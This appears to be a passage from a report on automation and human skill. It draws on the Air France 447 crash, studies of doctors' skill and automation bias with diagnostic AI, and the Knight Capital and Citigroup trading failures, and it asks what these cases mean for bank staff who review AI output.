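On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Search teams took nearly two years to find the wreck on the Atlantic floor and recover the flight recorders. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012.

The captain had gone to rest and two co-pilots were flying at 35,000 feet. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The co-pilot at the controls took over and pulled the nose up sharply. Eleven seconds after the alarm, his colleague said "we've lost the speeds". The flight computers had dropped the protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

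The aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and slowed down. The second co-pilot told the first several times to descend. The first co-pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The first co-pilot set full power and kept pulling up. By then, the second co-pilot's speed display had been working again for about 15 seconds.

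When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning stopped at about this time, because the system discards readings of the wing's angle when the measured speed is below 60 knots. Later the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, but the readings then became valid and the warning started again. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, and everybody on board died.

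The BEA listed several contributing factors but did not say how much each one mattered. It found that the co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls in simulator exercises at around 10,000 feet, in which they expected the warning and had prepared the response. Airline crews do not normally fly by hand at cruising height either, so this is mostly a case of never-skilling, in which the skill was never acquired.

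There are also some signs of decline. An internal Air France safety report, cited by the BEA, described the piloting abilities of some long-haul pilots as poor and noted a loss of general aeronautical knowledge. The more experienced co-pilot had flown 204 hours in the previous six months but made only nine landings. But nobody had measured this crew's handling skills over time, so we cannot tell whether they had declined.

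The BEA gave startle a major role. It thought surprise could explain the co-pilot's first violent pull on the controls, but it could only offer hypotheses about why he kept the nose up afterwards. It also criticised the displays. The crew received no message that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and came back, at times signalling a climb. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

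When the BEA studied earlier airspeed failures in cruise, it found that those crews had not applied the emergency manoeuvre either, and that almost all who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. Those aircraft stayed roughly on their flight paths and landed safely. So this crew handled the aircraft unusually badly, but their failure to diagnose the problem was common, and retraining two pilots would not have corrected it. The accident is better evidence of a gap in training, made much worse by confusing displays, than of pilots losing a skill they once had.

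### What regulators did about it

The BEA recommended that the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require regular exercises in hand-flying near the stall, including at high altitude, and that it include surprise in training. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). EASA published non-mandatory recommendations that April in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013). The FAA later issued a second alert, *SAFO 17007* (2017), and much longer guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022).

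The FAA's 2022 guidance is based on the principle that every pilot must be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, which includes being able to assess the situation, calculate and solve problems. It encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals manually, and potentially entire flights, with different combinations of aids switched off. The captain decides when this is sensible, given the weather, traffic and crew fatigue. The FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless validated scientific evidence supports them. Ebbatson's results show that recent practice helps but not how much is enough, so they would not justify a quota.

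The FAA also criticizes how the industry tests pilots. Many of the exercises that pilots must fly by hand are well known and repetitive, so they may not measure underlying skill. The agency suggests unexpected tasks instead, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without flight directors, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control.

The guidance is not binding, but US training rules require airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand. These include recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed, both of which the crew of Air France 447 failed to manage.

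The FAA still listed its 2022 guidance as active in January 2026, but it is harder to say whether any of this has restored pilots' skills. The FAA drew up a survey asking 324 operators how they had responded to the 2017 alert. Such a survey can only show which airlines changed their policies. Routine flights still give pilots little practice. At three large airlines, pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average, according to *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from RASG-PA, a regional aviation safety group for the Americas. A convincing evaluation would give pilots a test like Ebbatson's before their airline changed its policy and retest them a few years later.

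### Fewer accidents with weaker skills

Even so, flying has become much safer. RASG-PA says new cockpit technology has undeniably reduced the rate of fatal accidents, citing Airbus figures for successive generations of jets from 1958 to 2022. In the same advisory, it warns that dependence on automation may weaken manual skills.

Both can be true, because automation prevents mistakes on ordinary flights, and lost skill matters mainly on the rare flight where the automation stops working. If automation prevented nine crashes for every one that weaker handling caused, the total would fall by eight even as pilots got worse. We cannot work out the real ratio from Airbus's figures, because newer jets also have better engines and instruments, and training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

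The fall in accidents is consistent with the invented credit files, where, in a familiar market, AI with a weak reviewer still left fewer errors than an analyst working without AI. But pilots' loss of skill may still have done harm, since accidents might have fallen further if pilots had also kept in practice.

A crew that mishandles a failure endangers only one aircraft, but a fault in a widely used credit model can affect thousands of loans in the same week. The bank then needs many competent reviewers at once.

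### How far the comparison with finance holds

An airline pilot needs a licence and must regularly demonstrate flying skills to an examiner. Some people in finance need licences too, but a typical analyst or risk officer never has to show an examiner that they can find a mistake in a model's output. The pilot studies suggest that a bank should be selective in copying the simulator check, because a fifth of Ebbatson's pilots were weak despite passing their check, and practice in recurrent training made no visible difference in Casner's failure tests. If a bank planted the same few errors every year, it would probably test only whether its staff remembered them.

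The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) offers a more useful model. It replaces a fixed number of training hours with a detailed analysis of crew members' tasks and an evaluation, based on that analysis, of whether they can do the job. A completed online course on AI risk shows only that someone put in the hours, not that they can do the job.

Pilots also get quick feedback. If the airspeed drifts, the needle moves within seconds, and a bad landing is obvious to everyone on board. Lenders get feedback more slowly, so they learn less from practice, and a lender whose judgement has declined will see little sign of it.

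However, startle ruined the crew's response on Air France 447 within a minute, and outside fast trading, banking has no real counterpart to that. A loan officer who is surprised by a figure can put the file aside and ask a colleague.

The most important difference is the handover. The Airbus's autopilot disconnected with an alarm, so the crew at least knew that they now had to fly. An AI system that misreads a company's accounts keeps producing memos in the same confident tone, without any alarm to signal that a human should take over. The closest parallel in aviation research is Casner's test with the warnings disabled, in which pilots noticed 47 of 48 failures. But those pilots were in a simulator with researchers watching, and the faulty altimeter and heading indicator disagreed with other instruments in the same cockpit. A risk officer often has nothing to compare the AI's output with,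 and has to suspect the error from the output alone. That makes the job more like that of a doctor reading a scan that an AI has already marked as normal.

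## Doctors and AI that detects or diagnoses disease

Medical researchers have studied two kinds of performance that a bank would want to measure in its reviewers. Some measured doctors' unassisted performance by recording what they found with the AI switched off. Others showed doctors wrong AI advice and counted how often they resisted it, which is closer to a catch rate.

Most research on how well doctors perform without AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor draws a camera back through the large bowel and looks for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over the years, so the doctor removes them. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Detection software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*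 (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, the detection rate was about a fifth higher with AI, mostly because doctors found more very small growths.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after, on days when it was off. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

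The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, roughly the range of true changes that fit the data, runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

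The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. This suggests the growths doctors missed were mostly less serious. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have failed to detect a change of nearly half in either direction.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was higher than the 22.4% on days without it, but lower than the 28.4% before they started using AI. A bank that compared staff with and without AI only after introducing it could credit the AI with an improvement and miss an earlier decline that the AI had helped to cause.

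The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed that winter might explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but a larger share were men, who have more adenomas than women. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they used only two age groups, split at 60. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

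Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start. This may be partly regression to the mean, because a more ordinary quarter tends to follow an unusually good one.

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on. This would be automation complacency that persists after the software is turned off. So a poor result without AI is weaker evidence of deskilling than it seems, unless the person was clearly trying.

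Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, offer a more favourable explanation. Doctors may put less effort into spotting polyps because the software does that reliably, and more into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation, and think it becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is absent or misleading. The Polish study did not measure those other tasks, so nobody knows whether the doctors got better at them. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating".

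### Norwegian doctors after the AI had gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

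The Norwegian researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This is quicker than counting adenomas, which requires waiting for laboratory results, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of the polyp's size.

The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after the AI was removed. The final rate was probably higher than the first because stronger doctors did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase, not because the doctors had kept some of the gain. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates. Once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination, the odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no difference. The experienced doctors' rate changed little, from 28.3% before the AI to 26.7% with it and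 27.2% afterward.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Tested without AI | On AI-free days, while they used AI on other days | After the AI was removed |
| Counted as a success | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before and after, experienced | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
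| Odds ratio, experienced (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Odds ratio, less experienced (95% interval) | None took part | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

A result of "no significant change" does not rule out a fairly large one. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations an average of about 17 months after their first. Doctors at that stage might well improve with practice, which could have hidden a loss due to the AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time, but they acknowledge the problem.

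Individually, three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better. One fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, although that doctor did only 47 examinations in the last phase.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The results show less than the headlines suggest. Both intervals include a true odds ratio of 0.8, which would lower an experienced doctor's rate from about 28% to 24%.

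Overlapping intervals do not prove that two results agree. If we treat the two measures as equivalent, the odds ratios for experienced doctors differ by about 1.8 standard errors, a little below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. Including all 13 Norwegian doctors raises the difference to about 2.1, just above the threshold. These are rough calculations, and with so few doctors, two or three unusual ones could move the difference to either side of the threshold.

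The two studies used different measures, though. If the Polish doctors mostly missed adenomas smaller than 5 mm, the Norwegian study would not have detected a similar loss in Norway.

The difference in timing matters more for a bank. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and were tested on others, like a credit officer whose AI is down for an afternoon. The Norwegian doctors had months to readjust after the AI was gone, so any early dip in their performance would have been averaged with later results from the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is removed. The accountants at AccComp needed about two years to recover, but they had been away from their task for far longer than the doctors and had to learn rules as well as look carefully.

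A larger Japanese study also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put the software in half of one hospital's examination rooms and followed results for three years. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it, done by 53 doctors. In examinations without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an otherwise enthusiastic editorial, also points out that developers of the software were on the research team.

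In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) reexamined the Japanese data and noticed that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI but only 16 in the group with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese researchers answered in their *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across and so hardly needed software to find, and that the patients probably differed in ways nobody had measured. That explanation seems likelier, but anyone who has reviewed a file with forty minor warnings would recognize the kind of distraction Henry and East describe.

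Of the three colonoscopy studies, one found a loss and two did not, and none randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Experienced doctors may plausibly look less carefully on days when the software is off, but there is little evidence so far that they lose the skill permanently.

We know even less about never-skilling in colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five trials, found that trainees detect more adenomas with AI. Its priority question for future research is how well they perform without AI after training with it.

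### When the advice is wrong

None of these studies tested whether doctors notice the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested this mainly by deliberately showing doctors bad advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

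| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With good advice, the inexperienced radiologists were almost as accurate as the experts. A manager who looked only at those cases would think that the inexperienced radiologists could do the job. With bad advice, the experts were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced radiologists, but still wrong more often than right.

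The experiment compares good advice with bad, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Real mammography software also errs much less than 30% of the time, and no patient's health depended on the radiologists' answers.

Language models are more relevant to a bank because their conclusions come with fluent written arguments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could choose whether to consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the model's advice on three cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

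Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%, according to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the gap on those three was presumably larger than the overall gap of 11.6 points. The course did not prevent this harm. It may have reduced it, but every participant had taken the course, so there was no comparison group, as Sánchez notes.

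Such experiments may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several studies reporting the bias had used online workers who did unfamiliar tasks as fast as they could. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work.

An experiment with pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), fits that pattern. The pathologists first judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and from a wrong one to a right one 29 times. The share of the AI's errors that they missed must have been higher than 7%, because the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make switches to a wrong answer more common,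 though it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger.

People defer to human experts as well as to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much harm when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. A junior risk officer who accepts an AI's figure too readily might accept a senior colleague's just as readily.

### Citations that seem to support a mistake

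*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of these experiments, because it recorded each doctor's answer before and after the doctor saw the AI's, and the errors were the AI's own rather than planted by the researchers.

Forty-six doctors specialising in skin disease, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the AI's choice and the passages it cited from textbooks, guidelines and case reports. They judged whether the passages supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own. The AI ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that is no longer among the strongest.

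The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When doctors had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to support it.

These numbers are small, and the doctors decided for themselves which citations were convincing, so a doctor who was already unsure may have been easier to convince. The result is still a problem for banks, which often want AI systems to cite their sources so that staff can check the answers. A passage can be genuine and on the right subject without supporting the conclusion. For example, a credit memo might quote a borrower's real covenant but misapply it.

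The 64.6% figure leaves out cases in which the doctor was also wrong initially, so it doesn't measure how often doctors caught the AI's errors overall. The study's published counts are enough to work out what happened in all 92 decisions where the AI was wrong.

| | Decisions | Doctor right alone | Doctor right after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| AI wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
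| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

By this measure, the doctors corrected about a third of the AI's errors. The measure is strict, since a doctor who rejected the AI's answer but kept a different wrong one did not count as correcting the error.

The AI alone would have scored 88%, better than the doctors did with its help. The doctors corrected 31 of its errors but gave the wrong answer in 67 cases where it had been right. The worked example with credit files assumed that reviewers never replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but these doctors did. A bank that judged its staff only by the errors they caught might reward them for disagreeing with the AI at random.

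### Unassisted performance and catch rate

The same table shows why the two measurements differ. On the questions that the AI got wrong, the doctors were right 52% of the time when they answered alone and 34% of the time after seeing its answer. They had not lost any knowledge in the minute between the two answers. A test with the AI switched off would have recorded 52%, and a supervisor who relied on that test would have overestimated how well these doctors could protect patients from the AI's mistakes.

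But what the doctors knew on their own still limited how many of the AI's errors they could correct. In 44 of the 92 decisions, the doctor's first answer was also wrong, and none of those ended up right. In the other 48, the doctor started with the right answer but lost it by deferring to the AI about a third of the time. A bank therefore cannot make up for lost expertise by telling its staff to be more sceptical, though staff who have kept their expertise can still miss many of the AI's errors.

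The catch rate is the more direct measure for a risk officer, because the officer normally reviews a finished report while the AI is running and decides whether to believe it. Performance without the AI matters most if the system fails, if the bank withdraws it, as AccComp did with its accounting software, or if the officer has to rebuild a figure after finding it wrong.

An officer also has to notice what the AI has left out, such as a concentration of risk missing from the daily exposure report. The closest medical evidence is a small experiment, also described by Sánchez, with ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. They read the same 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. The lack of a mark seems to have reassured the readers.

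Even so, they should not necessarily switch the AI off. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, also covered by Sánchez, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual two human readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no higher. Readers can be worse at catching the AI's misses and still find more cancers overall, because the AI finds so many that they would have missed.

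Hospitals can usually learn from a biopsy or the next scan whether the doctor or the AI was right. Lenders wait much longer, and a single default does not show that an estimated chance of default was wrong. A bank would therefore find it harder to measure how often its staff catch the AI's mistakes in credit judgements than how often they catch plain errors of fact.

The AI's error rates in these experiments were also high. It was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, on one in eight of the skin questions, and, for the doctors given flawed advice, on half of the invented cases. A reviewer who sees one bad output in several hundred may catch a smaller share of errors than these doctors did, and a reviewer on a trading desk may have only seconds to catch each one.

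## Traders and risk staff who supervise trading algorithms

A trading algorithm is a program that decides when, where and in what quantities to buy or sell. An asset manager who wants to sell a million shares rarely offers them all at once, because that would push the price down. The broker's software splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sends them to exchanges over minutes or hours. Traders enter the order and choose the algorithm. Other staff set limits, watch for alerts or maintain the code, and any of them may have to notice that something has gone wrong.

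Errors build up much faster in trading than in lending, as the broker Knight Capital found in 2012 and Citigroup found in 2022. Regulators later reconstructed both failures in detail. The software at both firms followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense, but supervising it required the same skills as supervising AI does.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

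In 2005, Knight's order router, which turned parent orders into child orders, still contained a function called Power Peg that the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once the parent order was complete. The fault arose when Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code that year, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

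Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of employees automatic emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete. The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others.

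At the opening, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account, which had a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The firm's main risk screen did not show limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The screen also sent no automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures that morning were inaccurate.

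By the end, the unwanted positions were more than 3,000 times the account's limit, so the absence of that limit from the screen was probably not the main obstacle. Working out the cause was harder, because the account collected positions from several sources and staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones had come from.

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. The SEC did not describe the technicians' reasoning, but people naturally suspect new code when something breaks just after an installation.

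Even without understanding the losses, Knight's staff could have stopped them by disconnecting the router from the market, but the firm had no procedure that told staff when to do so. The SEC also concluded that either a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for acting on the emails could have prevented the whole event.

Knight had received a warning the year before. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test after trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

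### Citigroup

The Citigroup failure began with a human mistake, which the software turned into thousands of orders. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, each describe the failure in a *Final Notice* (2024).

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London broker to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the bank's exposure, a trader planned to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. One tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the trade directly into the order system, but put 58 million in the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollar value. At more than $7,600 a unit, the basket came to $444 billion.

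The trader checked the size in a field that normally multiplies the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used minus one as the price, and the field showed minus 58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. Reading them all would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them, which the trader could not override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader overrode them all without reading to the end of the list. The most useful warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom and gave no figure because the system lacked the market data to calculate one.

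Then a second window appeared for final confirmation. It showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, over 3,000 times what the trader had intended to sell, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Checks on entry to the algorithm stopped | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
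| Nothing suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was set to spread the orders over the rest of the day, so most of the shares never reached the market. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion worth in 14 minutes. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Two teams should have raised the alarm. The desk that normally watched the bank's own algorithmic orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that usually looked after external clients' trades. Within seconds of the start, 284 alerts about orders of more than $25 million each appeared on the stand-in desk's screen, but nobody there escalated them. Its staff noticed that the market was falling, and they phoned other trading desks and searched the news to find out why, without realising at first that their own bank was involved.

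The second team used a different monitoring system, which had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the stand-in desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything. It received no answer and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error almost by accident, after opening the bank's risk system at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected the bank to have an exposure of about $1.1 billion that would gain if share prices rose. Instead the screen showed an exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction, concentrated in European shares and growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30.

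In both checks, the trader compared a number on a screen with the number that should have been there. The first check failed because the screen only repeated what the trader had typed, while the second worked because the risk system calculated its figure from the trades. Casner's pilots could likewise check a faulty altimeter against other instruments.

### Missing skill, inattention and missing limits

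| | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill or knowledge | Technicians misdiagnosed the fault and removed working code | The stand-in desk did not normally monitor suspended orders from the bank's own traders |
| Inattention | Staff left 97 emails unread | The trader overrode unread warnings and accepted a total of $196 billion, and the stand-in desk did not escalate 284 alerts |
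| Missing automatic limits | No limit on the firm's total exposure could stop orders, and no control compared orders leaving the router with those entering it | No hard block covered the value of a whole basket |

Some of these entries could go in another row. For example, Knight's staff ignored the emails, but the firm had never asked them to treat such messages as alarms, so poor design explains the missed warning at least as well as inattention.

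Inattention is easier to identify at Citigroup. We can hardly expect anyone to read 711 warnings, but the second window showed a single, absurd total. Traders may have learned to dismiss such windows. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that problems with market data frequently triggered a particular price warning. That trader had also closed the window and sent the orders. A few months earlier, internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders in Europe overrode soft warnings appropriately. The traders' behavior resembles what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, although the regulators did not use the term.

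The explanation is less certain for the stand-in desk. The employee covering the alerts had taken over only eight minutes before the trade and, unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, had no chance to get a feel for the process beforehand. The desk was also answering clients' questions about the falling market. It may have lacked familiarity with these alerts or time to look at them, and the regulators did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

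Missing skill is the most speculative of the three explanations. At Knight, somebody who remembered Power Peg, which the firm had not used for nine years, might have recognised the name in the emails and guessed what was happening. But the SEC did not report who at Knight still knew about Power Peg, or whether anyone who did received the emails.

The regulators gave most weight to the missing limits. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the FCA found that the same block in London would have cancelled every order before any reached the market. Citigroup installed one there 11 days after the error.

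The case for such limits is especially strong in trading because orders are executed so quickly. Citigroup sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute. At that rate, even a skilled monitor who took only five minutes to notice the alerts, understand them and call the trader would have been too late to prevent about $500 million of sales, more than eight times the size of the intended trade. Citigroup's existing automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, while its two monitoring teams stopped none of it.

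But people have to set the limits and keep them up to date. One control suspended a share's orders if its price had moved by more than a set threshold. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the desk that later stood in on 2 May raised this threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change for more than two years, and a 5% threshold would have suspended more of the erroneous orders. In another part of the business, traders changed the limit on the size of automatic price quotes about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval. So even a firm that relies heavily on hard blocks needs staff who can judge where to set the limits.

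#### What the two cases say about deskilling

Neither the SEC nor the British regulators found that anyone's skills had decayed, but they had little reason to look, because they were examining whether the firms had complied with rules on controls. They did not test the staff's abilities or compare them with their abilities years earlier, so we cannot conclude that the skills were intact either.

The Citigroup trader, for instance, built the basket in the order system because another tool was down. If the trader normally used that tool, lack of practice could have contributed to typing the number in the wrong field. The two notices contain no information on how often the trader had entered baskets this way. But once the risk screen showed a figure that made no sense, the trader needed only three or four minutes, including failed attempts, to find the error and cancel the orders. That looks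 more like carelessness by a competent trader than lost skill.

The technicians at Knight misdiagnosed the problem, which is a clearer failure of understanding. But the router had always split orders automatically, so no human had recently given up that task and lost the skill. Better records of old code would probably have helped the technicians more than practice at trading by hand.

The two cases are also a biased sample, because regulators investigate when an error gets through and causes damage. If an experienced trader sees a strange order and quickly cancels it, the public usually never hears of it. We cannot estimate from enforcement cases alone how often people catch such errors or whether that rate has changed.

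The cases do show how much damage badly designed warnings and missing limits can do, whether or not anyone has lost skill.

### Sterling's fall in October 2016

One official investigation did suggest that a lack of expertise made a market failure worse. Early in the Asian trading day on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% and recovered within a few minutes. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, hosts a committee of officials who follow financial markets, and it published the committee's findings in *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017).

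The BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* found no single cause. It emphasizes the time of day, since fewer people trade sterling when London and New York are closed, and a given amount of selling then moves the price further. It also mentions heavy selling by firms that needed to hedge options, which are contracts whose value depends on the exchange rate. The falling pound triggered stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell at a certain price, and these pushed it down further.

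Staff expertise is only one part of this account. The investigators, as quoted by Business Insider, wrote that the staff on duty had less experience trading sterling and knew less about which algorithms suited the market conditions. They wrote that the presence of these staff "appears to have further amplified the movement".

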